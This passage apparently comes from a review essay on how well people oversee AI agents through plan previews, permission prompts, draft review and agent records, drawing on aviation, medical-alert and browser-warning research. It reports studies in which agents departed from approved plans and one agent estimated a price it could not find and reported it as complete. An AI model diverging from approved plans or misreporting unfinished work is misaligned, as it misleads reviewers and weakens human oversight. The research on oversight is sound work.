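The gain may be large for so few requests because the simulated users also gave feedback on the plan and answered the question themselves whenever the agent produced no final answer. The user with notes supplied the answer in 18% of tasks, or about 29 of the 162. The system as a whole solved about 35 more tasks with this user than without it, so if most of those 29 answers were right, they would account for much of the improvement. The notes described how a person had solved each task and often included the answer, which the researchers had instructed the simulated user not to reveal.

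This kind of simulated user is a good stand-in for a knowledgeable colleague who is always available and reads every plan. Mozannar and colleagues describe the results as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in at any time, not only when the agent asks. That would follow if real users were as attentive as the simulated one, but the experiments with people give little reason to assume they are.

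Their qualitative study of real users had twelve participants, all with some experience of agents. They spent an hour with the system and ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and comparing ticket prices for an aquarium. Many edited the plan before the agent started, usually to add a personal preference. Four said that the agent followed plans faithfully, but three others were disappointed that it hadn't taken their changes into account.

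These users didn't always act on the problems they noticed. One saw that the agent had returned five of the six recipes and decided that five were probably enough. Another realized that it was taking the aquarium's prices from an unofficial site and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Accepting five recipes is reasonable, since a missing one does no harm, but trusting the unofficial prices is harder to defend because the whole task was to find the right price.

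### The case for and against plan previews

The argument for a plan preview is that it lets the user catch errors of intent. An agent may misunderstand what the user wants, or know less than the user about how to get it. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a charger for a Surface laptop. A plan to search Amazon is reasonable, but the user may know that only Microsoft's own site sells the official one. Careful execution would not fix this, because the plan itself is wrong. The user can correct it in a few words beforehand, whereas finding out at the end would mean hours of wasted work.

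People also seem willing to object to plans. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of permission prompts. A rejected plan isn't necessarily flawed, but the figure suggests that people don't approve plans automatically.

One correction to a plan can prevent many bad actions, so even a mediocre reviewer may be worth the time. Suppose that one refund plan in 20 has a faulty rule for choosing customers, and that the rule would cause ten wrong refunds of $75.60 each. The expected loss is then $37.80 per plan. If a careful reading takes $5 worth of someone's time, it pays for itself once the reader catches about 13% of the faulty plans, ignoring the cost of wrongly rejecting good ones. He and colleagues' participants distrusted about the same share of flawed plans. A reader who knows the business should do better than strangers on a research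 platform, though nobody has measured by how much.

The main argument against plan previews is that the agent may not do what the plan says. In most systems a plan is text that the model reads along with everything else, and nothing forces it to comply. Liu and colleagues measured how far 21,120 runs by coding agents followed their instructions. Their compliance score combines three fractions, each between 0 and 1:

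compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3).

Coverage is the share of planned steps that the agent performed in any order, order is the share that it began in the right sequence, and fidelity falls when the agent adds kinds of steps that the plan didn't include. An agent that finds the faulty code, patches it and stops without testing the patch has done two of the four planned steps. It scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, or about 0.63 overall.

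Compliance varied by model. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug, while DeepSeek-V3 kept to the listed steps but often left some out or changed their order. Compliance was 13% lower, on average, on a harder set of problems, where users would most want the agent to follow the plan. The plans were general instructions from the software around the model, and no user had approved them, so the rates may not apply to a specific plan that someone has edited and approved. The models are also no longer the strongest available. But any plan that exists only as text may have less influence on what the model does next as error messages and file contents accumulate during a long run.

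An agent sometimes has to deviate from its plan, for example when a page is missing or a product is sold out. But according to interviews cited in *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), some developers treat the plan as a proxy for the work and review the finished code less closely. A plan preview could lead these developers to catch a smaller share of errors at a later check.

Even an agent that keeps to a good plan can get the details wrong. He et al. looked at 717 cases in which the agent had a top-rated plan, and it produced a wrong result in 235. In nearly half of these failures, it chose the right action but filled in a wrong value. A better model will make this mistake less often, but someone who approves only the plan still won't see a wrong value such as 84.00.

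Developers can keep a run closer to its plan. Liu and colleagues found that repeating the plan to the agent every five steps reduced violations and improved results. Magentic-UI goes back to the user for approval when it needs a new plan, so the earlier approval doesn't extend to work the user never saw. Neither method checks whether an individual amount is right.

Felder, Cena and Chen tried to make the plan easier to check. Their system, Waypoint, displays the agent's assumptions, lets a developer comment on specific parts of the plan, and has a place for acceptance criteria, the conditions the finished work must meet. Sixteen developers used both Waypoint and the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and Codex. With Waypoint, more of their changes concerned what the software should do and how to verify it, and fewer concerned how the plan was presented. They reported more control but spent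 longer on the review.

The extra time may be easier to justify if the criteria are still useful after the agent starts. In the refund task, a manager could add the condition that no refund may exceed the overcharge on the customer's invoice. Software could then check every payment against that condition and block the one for 84.00.

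## Experiments on checking drafts and finished work before release

A finished draft gives a reviewer more information than a plan or a permission prompt does. With prepare-only agents, the person who sends the email, merges the code or signs the document is expected to notice any errors beforehand. Researchers have tested whether people notice them, mostly by giving them faulty code, web research or letters to patients.

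### Code that passes its checks but is wrong

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to build six small functions each with a coding agent. Two of the agent's solutions were correct. Two failed the automated checks that participants had to pass before submitting their work, and a comment explained the problem. The other two had a silent defect, meaning the code was wrong but passed the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

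One silent defect was in a function that adds up a member's charges, where the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The rate depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 fixed a function that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. A different set of defects could therefore have produced a very different average. The researchers also traced how far people got in each task:

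| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

An approver can reject work without repairing it, so the four people who recognized a defect but didn't fix it can be counted as detecting it, which gives a detection rate of 45%. The rate would probably be lower in ordinary work, because two-thirds of the agent's first solutions in this study were wrong, and half of those failed visibly. Dissanayake and colleagues don't report how often participants broke correct code, so the false-stop rate is unknown.

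Approval by habit explains few of the 43 failures. In 37 of them, participants did some checking beyond what the study required, but most of that checking could not have exposed the defect. Some participants asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests without working out what might be wrong. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, by contrast, many people probably approved the dangerous command without reading it closely.

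### Confidence, activity and results

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked, measured by their ratings of confidence and thoroughness. Behavioral oversight is what they visibly did to gather evidence, such as reading the code, going back to the requirements or running tests. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect. Participants showed some behavioral oversight in 65 of the 71 tasks, but effective oversight in only 28.

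Participants' confidence did not reliably predict whether the code was correct. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company that sent only low-confidence work to a second reviewer would have sent at most nine of the 43 faulty functions.

Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more useful. They averaged 4.14 when participants fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. But the ratings mainly reflected how each person's checking varied from one time to another. Someone who generally gave high ratings didn't necessarily check more than a colleague who gave lower ones, so a manager couldn't use the ratings to identify careful reviewers.

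Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. They spent some of the extra five minutes repairing the code, so the difference doesn't show that they would have caught the other defects by looking longer. People who succeeded also spent a larger share of the task not typing (62% compared with 43%), possibly because they were reading or thinking. Typing speed and cursor movement didn't distinguish success from failure. Counting clicks in an audit would therefore be a poor way to tell whether a reviewer understood the work.

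Programming skill probably helped. The six beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

### Whether a visible failure makes people more careful

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 (9.1%) when a correct solution came in between. A visible failure might remind people that the agent makes mistakes, and one correct solution may have been enough to make participants relax.

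The evidence for this is thin. The 11 tasks came from six people, and one success in 11 is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 41%. The published totals also imply that participants fixed 14 defects after a visible failure, one more than the 13 counted in these two groups. If the extra fix was among the 11 tasks, the lower rate doubles to 18%. The difference was still statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they describe it as suggestive.

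Overall, participants did no better after a visible failure (40%) than before one (39%). They improved from 28% to 51% between rounds, after seeing their results for the first three tasks, though practice may have contributed.

If the brief effect is real, it offers little protection with a good agent. Most of that agent's drafts are correct, so a reviewer will usually have read several correct drafts just before one with a silent error.

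### Long records of an agent's work

A programmer can test code by running it, but to check an answer that an agent has gathered from several web pages, a reviewer usually has to follow how the agent reached it. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, examined this in three studies of Microsoft's Magentic-UI, each with 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

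In the first study, people worked with an agent to order pizza, collect recipes and compare aquarium prices. They got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe tasks and ten of 12 aquarium comparisons. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent estimated a youth price that it couldn't find. Three users noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Participants found the record of the agent's actions long and repetitive, especially when they came back to it after doing something else.

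The second study tested three shorter versions of the record: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to screenshots, and a specification that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the specification. Each version was tested on different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

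People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, but a flowchart of the agent's steps doesn't show whether the agent copied the right price.

The third study tested a new display that combined the specification with the full record. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary record, and half the answers in each set were wrong. The effect sizes below are Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two means in units of standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

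| | Ordinary record | New display | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when they caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence overall, out of 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when they missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

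With so few participants, most of these intervals include zero. The clearest result is that people who missed an error were more confident with the new display.

The small gain in accuracy came entirely from a drop in false stops, from two of 24 correct answers to none. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display. They accepted nearly half of the wrong answers even though they knew that their only job was to judge whether the answer was right.

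Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the display's green check marks made people too confident. The check marks made the answer quicker to review, but the researchers wrote the annotations by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as complete still got one. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

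### AI-drafted replies to patients

Doctors who review drafts know the subject and are used to being responsible for what they sign. In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained significant errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one draft misspelled a medication's name and another gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination. A third did not identify urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

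In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed, on average, two-thirds of the four faulty AI drafts. At least 13 missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of the 20 physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least four physicians must have edited each faulty draft but left the error in. A hospital that judged how carefully physicians review drafts by the share they edit would count these edited drafts as successful reviews.

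The patients were fictitious and there were only four errors, so the result is a rough guide to practice. Clinicians with real patients don't accept every draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that adoption was low in live pilots and that clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts. But a clinician may discard a draft because it is too long, so low use doesn't show that clinicians catch the errors in the drafts they keep.

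In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) compared drafts that clinicians at Stanford Health Care used with those they discarded. The used drafts averaged 0.27 errors and the discarded ones 0.69, which suggests that clinicians filter out some bad drafts. However, some subtle omissions were more common in the drafts they used. A language model labeled the errors, but in a sample of 100 messages it found errors in only 36, while a physician found them in 57.

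### Errors that leave no trace in the draft

Omissions are especially hard to catch when reviewing a draft. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, such as a made-up court case, from errors of omission, such as a controlling precedent missing from the draft. A lawyer can look up every case the draft cites, but nothing in it points to the case it left out, so Williams argues that the lawyer can find that case only by redoing the research.

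That claim is a little too strong, because an expert can sometimes see that something is missing without repeating all the work, especially with the original material at hand. Five of the 20 physicians in Biro and colleagues' study noticed the missed ketoacidosis, and they had the patient's message to compare with the reply. In the refund task, a clerk who also has the list of overcharged accounts can notice that a refund is missing.

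Reviewers also miss errors that are visible on the page. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the misspelled medication name. In law, *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, although these are among the easiest errors to check. The filings show that a signature doesn't guarantee even a basic check. They can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because nobody knows how many fabricated citations lawyers removed before filing.

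In 2026, New York's courts adopted a policy with a model rule that requires people to "carefully review" AI-assisted filings, and a signature certifies that they did. Williams found no studies measuring how likely reviewers are to catch the errors that AI makes in legal work. Medicine has a similar gap for software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. *From authoring to editing* points out that studies of these tools measure the time and effort they save, but not whether clinicians catch the tools' errors.

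*For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This result is far better than the others in this section, perhaps because a mistranscribed word often makes no sense in context and the doctor who dictated the note knows what it should say. A doctor reviewing an AI's own advice has no original to check it against.

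Experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos in *EduPanel* (2026) also caught large errors more often than small ones. They caught 29% of planted errors when the rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four. The overall detection rate was 44%, with a false-stop rate of 10%, so the experts could partly distinguish good ratings from bad ones. But they rarely revised their own ratings, even when they disagreed with the AI's, and a reviewer's doubts can prevent errors only if they change what is released.

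### Drafted messages in customer service

Customer service is the closest match to the refund task. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, where staff handle returns, refunds and delivery problems by chat. The company randomly gave some of them an AI assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and drafted a solution. Staff could send the draft, change it or ignore it.

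Staff with the assistant worked faster and received better ratings on average, but the share of customers who returned with the same problem within three days didn't change significantly. Among the top-performing fifth of staff, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose. Ni and colleagues attribute this to disrupted work habits, because these employees spent longer away from the chat and replied more slowly.

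The experiment had no planted errors, so it can't show how many bad drafts staff caught. Repeat contacts also reveal only the mistakes that customers complain about, and a customer who receives 84.00 instead of 8.40 may not complain.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes another Alibaba experiment, with 647 workers and 680,676 chats, in which staff intervened in an AI agent's conversations with customers. Their help preserved service quality when the system handed them a problem it couldn't solve, but was less effective when the customer was already frustrated. The system alerted staff in both situations, so they didn't have to notice an error on their own.

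### Carrying out an action compared with approving it

One argument for a prepare-only agent is that people may pay more attention to an action they carry out themselves than to one they approve. None of these experiments tests that directly. A direct test would have some people carry out a prepared action and others approve the same action, then compare how often each group catches errors.

How the indirect evidence applies depends on what "carrying out" the action involves. If the agent fills in everything and the person only presses "send", this differs from pressing "approve" mostly in the button's label. In Biro and colleagues' study, physicians sent the replies themselves and still missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, even though they could edit the text.

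Retyping the action takes more effort. A clerk who has to enter 84.00 into the payment system must read the number, which might prompt a look at the invoice. But the clerk can also copy a wrong amount accurately without wondering where it came from, or mistype a correct one. Rerunning the supplied example required similar activity from the programmers, and it rarely helped them.

The strongest case is for redoing the work independently. A clerk who calculates the refund from the invoice before looking at the draft has a figure to compare with the agent's. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, many participants repeated the task themselves in a browser, and the researchers think this may have evened out the results for the two displays. Participants as a group still accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The study doesn't report separate results for those who redid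 the work, so the benefit of doing so remains unknown. Several participants said they wouldn't redo the work in everyday life, particularly for minor tasks.

Repeating the agent's work isn't always reliable either, because a person can make the same mistake as the agent or a new one. In a study by Tang and colleagues, people who shopped and browsed without an agent fell for some manipulative designs more often than people who supervised one.

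Checking also takes time, and a person who repeats all of the agent's work loses most of the time the agent was supposed to save. Even correcting an AI draft may take longer than writing the reply from scratch, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which draws on 146,000 conversations between patients and physicians.

An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities by randomly assigning clerks to three groups that handle the same refunds, with the same planted errors. One group would click "approve", another would retype the agent's amounts into the payment system, and a third would calculate each amount from the invoice before seeing the agent's draft. If calculating caught more errors than clicking but retyping did not, the benefit would come from working out the amount independently, and a company could get it without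 having anyone enter payments by hand.

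## Evidence from aviation, medicine and security warnings

A 1990s simulator study of airline pilots came close to this experiment. Air traffic control was preparing to send clearances (instructions such as "descend to 10,000 feet") as digital messages instead of by radio. Pilots could enter the new altitude into the flight computer themselves, or the system could load it for them. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, reports that automatic loading left pilots less aware of what their aircraft was doing and less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above their current one. When the aircraft then climbed, they reacted late or looked for a fault in the autopilot. Entering the value by hand helped in this case, perhaps because it made pilots look at their current altitude.

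### Pilots who had to consent to the automation's plan

Automatic loading was one part of a larger study, *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001). Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances. Every descent contained a different conflict that should have made the pilot refuse or step in.

An earlier conference paper on the study, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999), distinguishes two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong, like the impossible descent. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is fine, but the automation does more or less than the pilot expects, or carries it out in an unwanted way. For example, when a 757 pilot changes the landing runway in the flight computer, the computer also deletes the altitude limits for the descent.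 Deleting them makes sense if the aircraft will now land from the opposite direction, but if it is only moving to a parallel runway, controllers still expect it to keep to the limits.

Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure. They did worst on implementation conflicts, and worst of all when the automation did more than they expected. Nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the computer page they needed to detect one error still failed to see it. Olson blames this on a cluttered screen of similar-looking numbers. The miss rate among all pilots must have been at least as high, because those who never opened the page couldn't have detected the error.

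Pilots of highly automated aircraft can miss unexpected changes because they check for what they expect to see. A pilot who has agreed to a new runway confirms that the new runway appears, and has no reason to check whether anything was deleted. Someone who approves a refund may likewise check the customer and the amount without considering whether the same tool call also closes the account.

According to Olson's dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), pilots detected fewer conflicts if they had high trust in air traffic control, but also if they had low trust in the automation. Distrusting a machine evidently doesn't help a person know where to look. Detection didn't improve steadily with experience either. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft were the least likely to notice the automation's inappropriate behavior, possibly because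 they had forgotten some of their training and hadn't yet seen enough to replace it.

Direct tests of this arrangement are still fairly uncommon. In the systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, only six studies, about a third of the total, had people respond to a machine's proposals. In a later experiment, *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people accepted 75.3% of the correct maneuver recommendations and 56.6% of the wrong ones, so they caught about 43% of the errors and wrongly rejected about 25% of the correct recommendations. People who used a more transparent version of the system accepted more of the wrong recommendations (60.6% against 51.3%), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

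Asking for consent has advantages besides catching errors. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, people working with drones performed better and reported less workload when the system asked for consent, or acted unless they vetoed it, than when it only gave advice. Stress was slightly higher with the veto than with consent, and one participant wanted to "confirm first before the drone does". The 206 airline pilots surveyed earlier also preferred consent. But Olson and Sarter's results show that pilots who have the control they want can still approve the wrong thing.

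### The ironies of automation and the out-of-the-loop problem

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the cause well before those pilots flew. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) dealt mainly with industrial plants, where computers controlled the process and an operator watched for trouble. Designers often automated because they considered the operator unreliable, but left the operator whatever tasks they couldn't work out how to automate.

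Monitoring is one of those tasks. A company installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. If the computer decides faster and takes more into account, the operator can't verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge also cited vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a source effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can "write down numbers without noticing what they are".

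The operator also has to take over when something goes wrong, which is when the job demands the most skill. But someone who has only been monitoring has had little practice. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* gives the example of Air France flight 447, whose automatic system handed control to the crew after a sensor failed. The accident report listed the lack of training in manual flying at high altitude as a contributing cause. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because people so rarely have to intervene.

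Loss of skill takes months or years to become a problem, but a person can lose track of the current situation within one flight. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. People who only supervise a task have a weaker picture of its present state and of what should happen next than people who carry it out, so they notice problems later and find them harder to diagnose. Bainbridge mentions that plant operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

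The pilots who blamed the autopilot for an unexpected climb were out of the loop in this sense. So was the crew of an American Airlines 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. Olson describes them hurrying to prepare for an approach they hadn't planned. They meant to fly to a navigation point called Rozo but entered "R", which the flight computer matched to a beacon far away in another direction. The aircraft began to turn around, and the crew didn't notice for almost a minute. They had relied on the computer to navigate and didn't know how close the mountains were.

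Most people who answer a permission prompt are in a weaker position than the plant operators, because they arrive from other work, see only one action and don't have fifteen minutes to catch up. But automation doesn't always make failures harder to detect. Olson cites studies in which pilots detected failures better with an autopilot because it reduced their workload without hiding what the aircraft was doing.

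### Why doctors override medication alerts

Prescribing software reverses the roles by checking the human's decision. When a clinician orders a drug, the software shows an alert if it finds a problem such as an allergy or an interaction, and the clinician can cancel the order or override the alert. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts.

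These figures could equally mean that the alerts were poor or that clinicians stopped paying attention, although people often treat them as proof of inattention. For example, a clinician is right to override a warning about a drug that the patient has taken safely for ten years, so an override rate is as ambiguous as an approval rate.

To separate poor alerts from inattention, someone has to examine the patient's record and judge whether each override was appropriate. Nanji and colleagues did this for a sample of overrides in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014), which covered 157,483 alerts. Clinicians overrode 52.6% of them, and about half of the overrides (53%) were appropriate. Two types of alert had almost the same override rate:

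| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Wrongly overridden, per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69 |

Clinicians overrode the allergy and kidney alerts at similar rates. They were usually right to dismiss the allergy alerts, since most were poor, but most of the kidney alerts were good. If every alert they accepted was valid, they heeded about 79% of the valid allergy alerts but only 24% of the valid kidney alerts, a difference that a hospital could not have seen from override rates alone.

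The pattern was similar in the same group's 2018 study of hospital inpatients, where 96.5% of allergy overrides were appropriate but only 2.2% of kidney-related ones were. The judgments also correspond to patient outcomes. In a 2018 study of 2,448 overrides in intensive care, Wong and colleagues judged 82% appropriate. Actual or potential harm from the drug followed 16.5% of inappropriate overrides and 2.7% of appropriate ones.

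Poor alerts may also cause inattention. Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians. The more alerts clinicians received, the less likely they were to accept them, particularly when many were repeats for the same patient. Workload had no clear effect, and clinicians didn't gradually stop responding to a newly introduced alert. This suggests that they were learning which alerts were uninformative, more than they were getting tired.

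A company could audit an agent the same way by comparing a sample of approved and refused actions with the invoices. The sample would also need to include actions that never triggered a prompt. Otherwise the audit would miss any errors among them, just as studies of overrides miss the dangerous prescriptions that the software let through without an alert.

### Browser warnings and habituation

Browsers show malware warnings for sites that carry malicious software, phishing warnings for sites that imitate others to steal passwords, and SSL warnings for sites whose identity the browser can't verify. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how people responded to 25.4 million such warnings in Chrome and Firefox. The data came from people's own browsing, where they had something to lose, unlike participants in a laboratory study.

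| Warning | Share of warnings that users clicked through |
|---|---|
| Malware and phishing, Firefox | About a tenth |
| Malware and phishing, Chrome | About a quarter |
| SSL, Firefox | 33.0% |
| SSL, Chrome | 70.2% |

Nearly all malware and phishing warnings are correct, so their click-through rate is close to a miss rate. People heeded roughly 75% to 90% of these warnings, whereas Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. One major difference is that the browser has already detected the danger and fills the page with a warning. A permission prompt usually looks the same whether the command is harmless or disastrous, so the user has to detect the danger.

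SSL warnings are harder to interpret because many are caused by badly configured websites rather than attacks, and in those cases clicking through may be the right decision. The large gap between the browsers suggests that design matters. Firefox required three clicks to continue and Chrome only one. But the number of clicks can't fully explain the gap, because Firefox's malware warning took fewer clicks to bypass than Chrome's and people still heeded it more often.

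The browsers also handled repeat visits differently. By default, Firefox remembered a user's decision to accept a site, while Chrome displayed the warning every time. Someone who visited the same misconfigured office site on 20 days would click through once in Firefox and 20 times in Chrome. A follow-up experiment, *Experimenting at Scale with Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Felt and colleagues, 2014), isolated the effect of design by showing a copy of Firefox's warning to some Chrome users. Click-through fell from about 68% to 56%, roughly a third of the gap between the two browsers.

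Akhawe and Felt also reviewed earlier laboratory studies. In one, 53% of all participants clicked through an SSL warning on a bank's site, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. In another, more than 40% said that being in a laboratory had influenced them to continue, because they felt safe or wanted to finish the task. These results support the suspicion that Anthropic's testers would have stopped more commands on their own computers. Real stakes don't guarantee caution, though, since Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of SSL warnings in everyday browsing.

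Habituation, a weaker response to something that repeats, is the usual explanation for ignored warnings. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson and colleagues (2015) showed people repeated warnings in a brain scanner. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply at the second viewing and continued to fall. This alone could mean only that people recognize a familiar image faster, but Vance and colleagues also measured behavior in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). In a three-week field experiment, people installed phone apps and saw a warning about the permissions each one requested. They heeded the warnings less and less as the experiment went on. In a separate five-day laboratory experiment, attention partly recovered overnight, which is some evidence that a break helps.

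However, habituation may not be the main problem with good warnings. In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, Malkin, Egelman and colleagues (2018) asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users why they had just heeded or ignored a real warning. Their reasons varied with the situation, and no single failure such as habituation dominated. Browser makers had improved their warnings by then, and people see browser warnings far less often than developers see permission prompts.

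### Why people miss rare targets

Even attentive people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in images cluttered with other objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

A detection rate can fall either because the reviewer has become worse at telling good from bad or because they now need stronger evidence before saying "stop". In later experiments with simulated X-rays of luggage, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that the second was the main reason. When targets were rare, people missed more of them but also raised fewer false alarms.

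To some extent this is sensible. A reviewer who wants to minimize expected losses should stop an action only when the evidence is more than β times as likely to come from a harmful action as from an acceptable one, where

β = [(1 − p) / p] × (D / L).

As in the net-benefit formula, p is the chance that an action is harmful, D is the cost of a wrong stop and L is the loss from a harmful action. With D at $20 and L at $5,000, β is 0.004 when half of all actions are harmful, so the reviewer should stop almost anything that looks slightly odd. When only one in 1,000 is harmful, β is about 4, and the reviewer should let some doubtful actions through. But people don't necessarily adjust to the stakes. In the 2007 experiments, several attempts to make participants more willing to report rare targets failed.

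People may miss some rare targets because they press "no target" too fast. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect of rarity largely disappeared when participants could correct their last answer. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people still missed many rare targets in harder luggage images, even when they could correct themselves.

The best evidence from real work comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%. Differences in case difficulty can't explain the gap, but the six radiologists also knew they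 were in a study.

This is close to the experiment that Hossain and colleagues recommend for permission prompts, which would keep the same cases but change the share of bad ones. The result suggests that a company can't estimate its approvers' everyday detection rate from a test in which half the requests are harmful. It also means that as an agent improves, its reviewers may become less likely to catch the errors that remain.

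### What carries over to agents

The effect of rarity probably carries over best to agent approval, because it depends on how often people expect to find a problem and it persisted among trained radiologists. The exact percentages don't carry over, because someone searching a bag for a weapon knows roughly what weapons look like, while a harmful agent action has no typical appearance. For example, the same payment call can be correct for one customer and wrong for the next.

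Olson and Sarter's main finding may understate the difficulty for agent users. A 757's flight computer deletes the altitude limits every time a pilot changes the runway, so an airline can teach its pilots to expect this. An agent may carry out the same request differently on different days, so its user has no comparable rule to learn. Pilots also have years of training, a second crew member and instruments in fixed positions, while many agent users have none of these. Unlike pilots, though, agent users usually set the goal themselves, so they may quickly recognize an action that doesn't serve it.

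Fixed procedures offer less protection than they seem to. Bainbridge pointed out that procedures can't cover every situation, so operators have to fill the gaps. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that this adaptability is an asset designers wrongly try to suppress. Procedures leave more gaps in an AI agent's work because users choose agents for tasks whose steps they can't list in advance.

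Medication alerts and browser warnings are also much shorter than an agent's record. An allergy alert names a drug and an allergy, which the clinician can compare in seconds. Mitchell and colleagues list what a person overseeing an agent would have to follow, including its written reasoning, its choice of tools, the values it enters, its changes of plan and its exchanges with other software. Much of this appears too fast to read, and some of it can change or disappear before anyone reads it.

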